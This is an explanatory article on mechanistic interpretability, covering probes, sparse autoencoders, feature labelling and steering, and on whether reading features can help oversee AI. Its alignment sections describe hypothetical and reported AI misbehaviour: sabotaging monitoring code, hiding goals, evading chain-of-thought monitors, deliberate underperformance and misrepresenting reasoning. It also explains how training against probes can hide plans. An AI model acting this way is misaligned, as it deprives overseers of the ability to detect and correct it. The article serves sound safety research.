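# Can reading concept features in a neural network support AI alignment by explaining how the network reasons?

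## What are concept features, and how are they found?

A concept feature is a pattern inside a neural network that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as "Texas", "deception" or "this is a test". Searching for these patterns is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal workings. Much of the interest in this field comes from people who work on AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to have the goals and behavior that its developers and users intend. They hope that seeing which concepts a network uses would show how it reasons, so that people could check and correct its reasoning.

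*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design a training process, and the network's mechanisms emerge from that process whether or not anyone understands them. Because nobody puts the concepts in by hand, researchers have to look for them, usually in the numbers the network computes between input and output.

### From text to activations

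A language model takes in text and predicts how it continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model. The lists pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes an update to each list and adds it, so what earlier layers contributed remains available for later layers to use or alter. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One of the likely tokens is added to the text, and the process repeats.

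An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one piece of input, usually one token. Because layers also pass information between tokens, an activation carries information about the context as well as its own word. By the middle of the network, the activation at "bank" in a sentence about trout differs from the one in a sentence about mortgages. To read that difference from thousands of numbers, researchers need some idea of how the network encodes it.

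### Concepts as directions

Most of the field assumes that a network represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. An activation with two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and a direction is an arrow from the origin. Nobody can picture the space for an activation with four thousand numbers, but lengths and angles work the same way there.

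Some of the early evidence came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks learn for single words. In the best-known case, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen" (discussed in Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). One direction seems to correspond to gender and another to royalty.

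To measure how strongly a concept is present, take its direction as a list v of length one and compute the dot product with the activation: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of furriness. If an activation reaches far along the furriness direction, the network is at that layer representing the input as strongly involving fur. Several concepts can be present together, and then their directions add. In the version that *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives, an activation x is roughly

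x ≈ b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

where b is a constant, the v's are concept directions nearly at right angles to one another, and each a is the strength of one concept on this input.

An engineering reason to expect this arrangement is that a layer mostly computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, and a single weighted sum can pick out anything that lies along a direction. Elhage and colleagues add that a concept may be a very complicated function of the text, because only the last step, from the strengths of the concepts to the activation, has to be linear.

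*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists concepts that researchers have found as directions in various models, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, truthfulness and political leaning. It also distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. Days of the week count against the strong version because they lie around a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.

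### Why single neurons mix concepts

A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its output is one number in that layer's activation. Some neurons in image networks stand for a single concept, but such neurons are rare in language models. When a neuron does stand for one concept, the concept is easy to find by checking which inputs activate the neuron.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older image network responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing the concepts as overlapping directions.

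A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A few thousand neurons could therefore, in principle, represent a vast number of concepts. However, when one concept is present, it also slightly affects readings taken along neighbouring directions. This interference can be tolerable if most concepts are absent most of the time, because few of them then interfere at once.

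Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, in which two yes-or-no features are stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that the first feature is present, and −1 means that the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature independently appears in 5% of inputs, both appear in one input in 400. Recovering the features takes a nonlinear step, such as the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A linear function of h can account for at most half the variation in either feature, however rare the features are.

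Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained a tiny network on five made-up features of differing importance, with only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

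Polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two concept directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the directions don't overlap. The paper therefore defines superposition as concept directions that overlap while some decoder can still recover each concept's value to a stated accuracy. Whether or not the directions overlap, finding the concepts requires looking for directions that run across many neurons.

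### Probes

If a researcher already knows which concept to look for, the simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect that concept from a model's activations. The researcher runs the model on texts with and without the concept, records the activations at some layer, and trains the classifier to separate the two groups. If the classifier is linear, its weights define a direction, and the probe classifies a new activation as containing the concept when the activation extends far enough in that direction. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method under that name as a way to see what each layer contributes.

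Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended the idea with a method called TCAV. To get a direction for "striped", they trained a linear classifier to tell pictures of striped things from random pictures; some concepts needed only 30 images. For each photograph in a set of zebra pictures, they then computed whether moving the activation slightly along the striped direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of photographs for which it would, and it measures how much stripes matter to the network's classification of zebras. Even a random collection of images yields a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores stayed consistent.

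A probe's success depends on researchers choosing the right property to test for. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers instead tested whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, which showed that the first probes had missed information about the board that was already in the activations.

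### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does not need anyone to name a concept in advance. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. Its task is to take an activation apart into a few features from a large dictionary and then rebuild the activation from those features alone. For an activation x, the computation runs

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

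and training adjusts the weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The top line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix W_enc is a template for one feature, and multiplying it by the activation x measures how well the two match. The bias b_enc shifts the result, so it can act as a threshold. ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The output is the code f, a list with one number for each feature in the dictionary, giving that feature's strength on this input. The code is normally much longer than x.

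The next line is the decoder. Each column dᵢ of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's strength, sums the results, and adds a constant baseline b_dec. This has the same form as the sum of concept directions above, except that the directions are learned during training.

The SAE's loss has two terms. The first is the squared distance between the original activation x and the rebuilt one, which pushes the SAE to keep the information in x. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of all the feature strengths, which pushes the SAE to use few features and to use them weakly. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025), a high λ makes the SAE produce very sparse codes but lose information, while with a low λ, it rebuilds the activation well but uses so many features that people struggle to interpret them.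 The SAE could also avoid the penalty by making every strength tiny and every direction long. To prevent this, designers fix the length of each direction at one or multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

A small example shows why the penalty matters. Take three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The three directions add up to zero. Suppose that the activation is x = 2d₁ = (2, 0) and the baseline is zero. The code (2, 0, 0) reconstructs x exactly, and so does (3, 1, 1), because the extra d₁ + d₂ + d₃ is zero. In fact, the codes that reconstruct x exactly are all those of the form (2 + c, c, c) with c ≥ 0. There are infinitely many of them, and they all have the same reconstruction error, so we need the penalty to choose between them. Among these codes, the penalty is λ(2 + 3c), which is smallest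 when c = 0. This gives (2, 0, 0), whose only active feature is the one we used to build x.

The encoder can find this code in a single pass. If its templates are the three directions and its biases are zero, the matches with x are 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU turns them into (2, 0, 0). This example also shows why the method has to assume that features are rare. If all three were present at equal strength, the activation would be zero, and no decoder could distinguish that from the absence of all three.

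The penalty also makes SAEs of this design tend to understate how strong features are. With λ = 0.2, for example, the code (1.9, 0, 0) has a slightly lower loss than (2, 0, 0), because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error in the rebuilt activation. Some later designs drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the largest strengths, setting the rest to zero.

Real dictionaries are far bigger. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the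 variation in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active across a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. Researchers still disagree about whether networks are fundamentally made of such features or whether the features are a convenient description after the fact, and Bricken and colleagues took no position.

### Labels

The features in a newly trained SAE have no labels. Feature 31,164,353 in the largest Claude dictionary, for example, is a direction and a strength, and someone has to work out what it responds to.

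Researchers usually label a feature by running a large body of text through the model, sorting the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and reading the top ones. For this feature, the top passages are nearly all about the Golden Gate Bridge, so "Golden Gate Bridge" becomes its label. People cannot do this by hand for millions of features, so they give the job to a language model. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write descriptions of the neurons in the much smaller GPT-2.

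A description can then be tested by giving a model only the description and asking it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to passages that weren't used to write it. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand activating passages for each of a few features, from 0 (no connection to the description) to 3 (a clean match). The passages that activated the bridge feature most strongly scored well, while weaker activations tended to be on passages about other bridges and tourist sights. The feature also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, even though the SAE was trained only on text.

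Such checks test whether the concept is present when the feature fires, but it is usually harder to measure whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues could measure both for one feature because its label, "Arabic script", has a clear definition. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature sometimes did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", where another Arabic-script feature was active.

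Researchers often have to revise a feature's label as they test it on more inputs. One Claude feature responded to a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It also responded to mistakes in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It ignored the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it wasn't a feature for typing errors in general, and it responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. Templeton and colleagues settled on the label "code error", while acknowledging that other features probably cover other kinds of error.

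### Steering

All of this evidence concerns what activates a feature. A feature could match its label perfectly and still have no effect on what the model writes. Steering tests for an effect by changing the feature while the model runs. The researcher runs the model up to the relevant layer, replaces the activation x with x + (s − fᵢ)dᵢ, and lets the remaining layers process the result. This moves the activation along the feature's direction dᵢ, changing the feature's strength from fᵢ to a chosen value s. Setting s to zero removes the feature.

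When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic-script feature while the model processed Arabic text, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. They also held the feature at its maximum while the model continued the number sequence 1 to 10, which would not normally lead to Arabic, and the model produced Arabic script.

Templeton and colleagues held the bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This behaviour was new evidence about the feature's label, because the label was based only on passages in which the feature was active, and the feature would have been inactive in this conversation without the intervention. The researchers also raised the code-error feature on a correct program, and the model made up an error message. When they set the same feature far below zero on a faulty program, the model predicted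 the output that the program would have given without the fault. Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. When the researchers raised it and showed the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

### Early history

Researchers were looking for concepts in image networks years before anyone trained a dictionary on a language model. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared single units with hand-marked pictures covering 1,197 visual concepts. They counted a unit as a detector when the regions that activated it overlapped enough with the regions showing the concept. When they randomly rotated one layer's activation space, which loses no information, single units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. TCAV, from the same year, used directions across many units. *Toy Models of Superposition*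 (2022) gave the field its explanation of mixed neurons and popularized the phrase "linear representation hypothesis"; Lee and colleagues count two new papers using the phrase that year and 447 in 2025. *Towards Monosemanticity* applied an SAE to a one-layer language model in October 2023, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* followed in May 2024 with the millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 at about the same time, and Google DeepMind trained them on its open model Gemma 2. Some newer tools, including the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, turn activations into words without a dictionary.

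## Why would exposing a network's concepts help to align it?

A model's behaviour often has more than one plausible explanation. Suppose a coding model adds a security flaw to the software that monitors it. It may have misunderstood the task, or it may be trying to escape monitoring. Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses a similar example to point out that the two cases call for very different responses. Developers would need to fix a confused model, but scheming would be a reason to warn others.

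Good behaviour can be ambiguous too. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, considers a model with misaligned goals that might do nothing noticeable for months after release because it has decided that it cannot risk discovery. Its clean record would not show that it was aligned. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for its earlier models, because it would have expected some of them to try this and fail. It gave the lack of such failures less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a larger step up in ability than previous releases. If people could read the concepts behind a model's actions, they might not have to rely on its record.

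### The argument in five premises

The hope that concept features will help with alignment depends on five premises:

1. Recovery: the network reasons with concepts that some method can recover from its activations.
2. Labelling: the labels that people or models give to those concepts describe them correctly.
3. Explanation: the concepts and the connections between them explain why the model acted as it did.
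4. Detection: if the model's reasoning is misaligned, the explanation will reveal it.
5. Response: overseers can act on what they learn, and the method stays reliable when they do.

Each premise could fail even if the ones before it hold, as the coding model shows. Recovery fails if the method misses the concept that mattered, which could lie in the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder doesn't reconstruct. Labelling fails if a feature called "sabotage" also responds when the model is trying to prevent sabotage. Explanation fails if the model represented the idea of escaping monitoring only because the code was about monitoring, and the flaw was an ordinary mistake.

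The last two premises, detection and response, can fail even when the explanations are good. Developers may not detect a harmful plan if each step the model took to reach it looks harmless. If they do get a warning, their response fails if they retrain the model until the warning disappears but the model keeps making the same plan in a form that the method can't read.

### What each use requires

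Few of the uses that researchers propose need all five premises at full strength.

| Proposed use | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Finding hidden goals before release | Recovery and labelling, to give investigators leads; all five, to rule hidden goals out |
| Monitoring a model in use | Recovery, labelling, detection and response, for a few chosen concepts |
| Tracing the cause of a bad act | Recovery, labelling and explanation; detection as well, to clear the model of bad intent |
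| Checking a chain of thought | Recovery, labelling and explanation; detection as well, to trust a clean result |
| Editing goals directly | Recovery, labelling, explanation and response |

Before a release, auditors want to know whether a model has goals that would lead it to sabotage safety research, leave back doors in code or corrupt the training data of later models, all of which Anthropic lists as risks. A feature that hints at such a goal is useful even if the dictionary of features is incomplete, because auditors can investigate it with other tests. Ruling such goals out is far harder, because the relevant feature might be missing from the dictionary. Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that a complete list of a network's features would be a powerful basis for claims about what the network will never do.

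Monitoring doesn't require an explanation of how the model reasons. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so running it on everything the model does takes very little extra compute. However, bad actions are rare, so false alarms can outnumber real detections. Suppose a model takes a million actions a day, ten of them sabotage, and a probe catches 90% of the sabotage but wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. Each day, it will flag 9 real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones. Google DeepMind therefore suggests using probes as a first layer, then investigating whatever they flag with slower, more expensive methods.

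That investigation is meant to find the cause of a particular act, which is where explanation matters most. The Google DeepMind team prefers this goal to proving that a model is aligned, because investigators only have to gather evidence about one hypothesis and one event. The evidence also has to persuade people outside the team, since a finding that a model is scheming might justify costly action. But investigators can conclude that the model was confused rather than scheming only if their method would have detected signs of scheming.

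A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Overseers can read it, but the model may leave out something that affected the answer. To check for this, researchers look in the model's activations for a concept that never appears in the text. They must also show that the concept influenced the answer.

The most ambitious use is to edit a model's goals. In the 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth assumes that a capable AI will contain a general-purpose search process, which takes a goal and looks for a plan to achieve it. He also assumes that the AI will have an internal concept close to something people would want it to pursue, such as human values or what its user intends. Researchers would find both and make the concept the target of the search. Training would then not have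 to instil the right goal, because people could set it afterwards.

The steering researchers have done so far falls well short of retargeting. Raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature made Claude describe itself as the bridge, but retargeting would have to redirect the model's planning while leaving its knowledge and skills intact. It would fail if a model's planning consisted of many habits and shortcuts, with no single place where the goal is stored.

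### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a problem directly relevant to labelling. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI predicts what the vault's cameras will show if the AI takes a given series of actions, and people approve the actions if the predicted video looks good. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might be able to predict this, but the people would see a video of a safe diamond and approve the actions.

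To address this, people could train a second system, a "reporter", to read the AI's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", using cases in which they are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The first, which ARC called the direct translator, reports whether the AI's internal state represents the diamond as being there. The second, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

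In every training case, people judge correctly whether the diamond is there, so neither reporter makes errors. If a thief has taken the diamond and fooled the camera, a person would think it is still there. The direct translator then gives the right answer, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is there. More training data helps only if it includes cases in which the video is misleading but people know the truth, and in the cases that worry ARC most, only the AI knows the truth.

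A probe is a simple kind of reporter, so it has the same weakness. Researchers who train one on lies that people have caught may get a direction for "lie that a person would catch". A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labelled answers, but the problem returns when someone labels the features. A feature for "the diamond is there" and a feature for "a person would think the diamond is there" would activate on the same passages whenever people can check the answer, so a person could not tell them apart by reading the passages that activate each one most strongly.

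ARC considered several ways of making training favour the direct translator and found a possible counterexample to each. For example, favouring the simpler reporter could backfire if the AI represents the world very differently from people, because imitating a person may then be simpler than translating the AI's knowledge into human terms. ARC was looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so a method that fails this test might still work on many real systems.

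Researchers have made more progress on an easier version of the problem, in which a model keeps a secret that they already know. This lets them score any method by whether it recovers the secret. Google DeepMind's team thinks that reliably extracting such secrets would be very useful, though success wouldn't show that a method works when nobody can check the answer.

### How much understanding is enough?

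Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for interpretability in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that training could unintentionally give an AI a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and that developers can't catch it thinking deceptive or power-seeking thoughts if they can't see inside it. He wanted developers to have something like an MRI for models, which they could use to find a problem and, after treating it, to check whether the treatment worked. He saw a race between this work and advances in AI capabilities, and said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

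Olah has been giving similar reasons for longer. According to a 2019 summary of his views by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, Olah thought auditing a model's internals would give developers a second chance to catch problems missed during training. He also hoped that developers who understood their models would learn what each change in training does, and that overseers could judge how a model reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its interpretability research, has the more modest aim of understanding models in order to plan better for safe AI.

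Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defended the goal of fully understanding networks in his 2025 post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the programmer can stay wrong about the program for a long time. A proper debugger exposes mistaken assumptions that the programmer didn't know to test. Gao also argued that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, and that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

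Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think this goal is a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also from 2025, they argued that a large network is a complex system whose behaviour may not reduce to mechanisms a person can follow. A model can take up a terabyte, and an explanation short enough for a human to understand may have to leave out things that matter. They added that years of work on such explanations had produced little of practical use.

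Gao's supporters could reply that an investigator needs to understand only the parts of the network that bear on one question. This helps, but some safety questions depend on the whole network. For example, someone who finds the mechanism that makes a model refuse to sabotage code still has to show that no other part of the network can override it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend a top-down form of concept reading, which starts with a concept such as honesty and looks for the pattern across many activations that corresponds to it. Researchers must still recover and label that pattern. Because this approach does not build an explanation from small mechanisms, it suits monitoring a network better than tracing what caused it to act as it did.

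The Google DeepMind team, which in 2025 moved away from the goal of near-complete understanding, also looks for uses that don't need it. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but weak at being complete or precise. One of its examples is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers can subtract a direction representing this recognition from the activations and see whether the model behaves worse when it no longer represents the situation as a test. The direction only has to work well enough for this experiment, so researchers can leave most of the network unexplained.

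### Would misaligned reasoning show up?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety, raised a different objection in his 2023 post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He doubted that anyone could detect deception by searching for it inside a network, because a deceptive plan need not correspond to any one feature. He drew on the post *Deep Deceptiveness*, in which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described an AI trained not to think deceptive thoughts. The AI keeps solving ordinary problems, and some of its solutions happen to get around the obstacles that its training created. It ends up deceiving people without ever having a thought that a deception detector would flag.

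The case is hypothetical and has a partial answer. To mislead people reliably, an AI has to take some account of what they know and what they will check. Overseers could therefore look for the model's representations of them, even if no feature deserves the label "deception". However, a helpful model also has to consider what its users know. Telling a deceptive model from a helpful one requires finding out how the model uses this information, which depends on the explanation premise.

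Segerie also argued that other methods could serve many of the same purposes with less effort, for instance putting a model in a situation where it could misbehave and seeing what it does. This objection is strong unless the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and examining its activations is one of the few ways to find out whether it does.

### What can people do after a warning?

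Suppose the method works and reveals that a model is planning something terrible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in his 2022 post *AGI Ruin* that this discovery would not tell anyone how to build an equally capable model that wasn't planning it. A developer could refuse to run the model, but another developer might build a similar one soon afterwards.

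Retraining the model until the warning stops carries its own risk. Suppose that developers add the reading of a "harmful plan" probe to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

total loss = task loss + μ (w · x)

Here x is the activation, w is the probe's direction, and μ sets the weight of the penalty on the probe's reading, w · x. Training can lower this reading by stopping the model from making harmful plans, as the developers hope, or by leading it to represent the same plans along another direction. As Yudkowsky writes, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." If the plans help the model to score well on its tasks, training may favour moving them to another direction, because that removes the penalty while keeping the task loss low.

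One reply to Yudkowsky's objection is to keep the detector out of training. In Amodei's comparison, the second scan is informative only if the treatment didn't work by fooling the scanner. After a warning, developers could look for the cause, change the training data, and then test the model with a detector that played no part in the change. This only partly answers the objection, because developers who repeat the cycle many times and keep only the models that pass are still selecting for models that the detector doesn't flag.

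Some researchers use a model's internals during training, for example by blocking a direction for an unwanted concept so that the model learns another way to do the task. The Google DeepMind team finds this promising but expects any such method to fail if training pushes against it hard enough. The team is most hopeful about cases where two solutions are about equally easy to learn and a mild push determines which one the model learns. It also compares every such method with the simpler option of improving the training data.

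Another reply is that, although interpretability can't supply a safe design, good evidence of scheming could still persuade a company or a government to stop. The Google DeepMind team tells people who want AI progress to pause that rigorous evidence would help the world respond properly to an early warning. Better features won't determine whether other developers also stop, because that is a political question.

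### Why the question became more pressing in 2026

Reading the chain of thought has been one of the most practical ways to oversee a model. It works best on hard tasks, where the model has to write down intermediate results that overseers can read. A model with 100 layers can perform at most 100 layer-steps in sequence before it produces a token, so for a longer computation it has to read back what it has written. The Google DeepMind team described chain-of-thought monitoring as surprisingly helpful but fragile, because a change in how developers train models could accidentally break it.

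A 2026 finding suggests that overseers can rely less than before on reading a model's chain of thought. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without writing its reasoning down. The more a model can solve this way, the more of its reasoning overseers will miss.

The other finding, from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), is that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors in tests, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The news site Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

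Forkast also reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth". Models with this design run some of their layers repeatedly before writing the next token. If the 100-layer model ran all its layers eight times, it could take 800 sequential steps between tokens. The Google DeepMind team had already warned that the field would probably move towards models that reason in vectors instead of words. It wanted interpretability researchers to prepare a replacement for the chain of thought, such as a way to translate the hidden reasoning back into language.

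OpenAI gives some reasons for reassurance. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may mostly be a risk on tasks that need less reasoning.

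*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, questions whether OpenAI has shown that Astra can't hide reasoning in text, and suggests that some of the model's better behaviour might be a warning sign. The doubt is reasonable, because having few flags is weaker evidence when a model has become better at avoiding them. OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

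Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos Preview had shown two ways a model's words can mislead. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which the model took over a task that already contained small attempts to compromise research. The later of two versions continued the attempts in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. When it did, its output was much more likely than Opus 4.6's to misrepresent its chain of thought. An overseer could have noticed that mismatch by reading the chain of thought, but the second problem leaves no such trace in the text. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, reports that Anthropic used tools that turn activations into words and found that in about 29% of test sessions the model represented that it was under evaluation without saying so.

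Mythos 5.2 appears to be more aware of tests than earlier models. Anthropic had an AI investigator examine the model's internals during audit conversations, and a judge then scored the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the conversations, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in the audit's other results.

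## Do the features belong to the network or to the method that found them?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) returns a dictionary of features for any activations, so the dictionary alone is weak evidence for the recovery premise, which is that some method can find the concepts a network reasons with. If the features belong to the network, repeated runs should find much the same ones, and an untrained network should yield nothing comparable. Researchers have run both checks, and the results count against treating an SAE's dictionary as a list of the network's own concepts.

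### Reconstruction and recovery

Researchers usually judge an SAE first by how well it rebuilds the activations. The standard measure is explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̂ is again the rebuilt activation, and x̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means the SAE rebuilds every activation perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always outputting the average.

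A high score doesn't show that the SAE found the right parts, because different parts can add up to the same activation. Suppose a network stores "French" along the direction (1, 0) and "legal text" along (0, 1), and one passage has the activation (3, 1). The correct dictionary rebuilds it with strengths 3 and 1. A dictionary with the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 also rebuilds it exactly, with strengths of about 2.83 and 1.41, but neither of its features means "French" or "legal text".

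Designers add the penalty on feature strengths to settle such cases, and it works here because the strengths add up to 4 in the correct dictionary and 4.24 in the other. But suppose that nearly all the French passages in the training data are contracts, with activations close to (1, 1). For each of these passages, the strengths in the correct dictionary add up to about 2, while a single feature along (1, 1)/√2 has a strength of about 1.41. The penalty then favours a feature for "French contract" even if the network handles the language and the type of text separately.

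Training pushes a sparse autoencoder (SAE) towards the description of the data that gives the lowest loss, which may not match the network's concepts. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, note that the classical proofs that concepts can be recovered typically assume they occur independently and their directions overlap little.

Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data with known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four leading SAE designs on these activations, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They scored recovery by comparing each true direction with the closest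 one in the SAE's dictionary.

In the easier version of the test, all the true features were equally common. Three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained around 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. TopK fixes the number of active features on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter limit made training less likely to settle on substitutes for the true features.

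In real data some concepts are far more common than others, so the team also ran a version in which the features' frequencies varied widely. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. This is bad for oversight because a concept such as a plan to sabotage a project should be rare, and an SAE could miss it with almost no effect on its reconstruction score.

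We can't estimate from the experiment what share of a real model's concepts SAEs miss. Its artificial activations are more crowded than real ones, with one active feature for every 5 numbers, while the SAEs that the same team trained on a real model had one for every 7 to 29. But the artificial features occurred independently, and Korznikov and colleagues expect the correlations in real data to make recovery harder.

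### Comparisons with random features

On real models, researchers have to rely on indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether those tests can tell a trained SAE from one with random parts. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, then trained three handicapped versions for comparison:

- With a frozen decoder, each feature keeps a random direction, and training adjusts only when the SAE uses it.
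- With a frozen encoder, each feature responds to a random pattern, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The paper's headline comparison shows little difference between the trained SAEs and the baselines:

| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline |
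|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a feature's label whether it fires | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept with the best single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving related facts alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, a researcher might swap in feature strengths from "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still expects Parisians to speak French. The detection result occurs because, among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given topic by chance.

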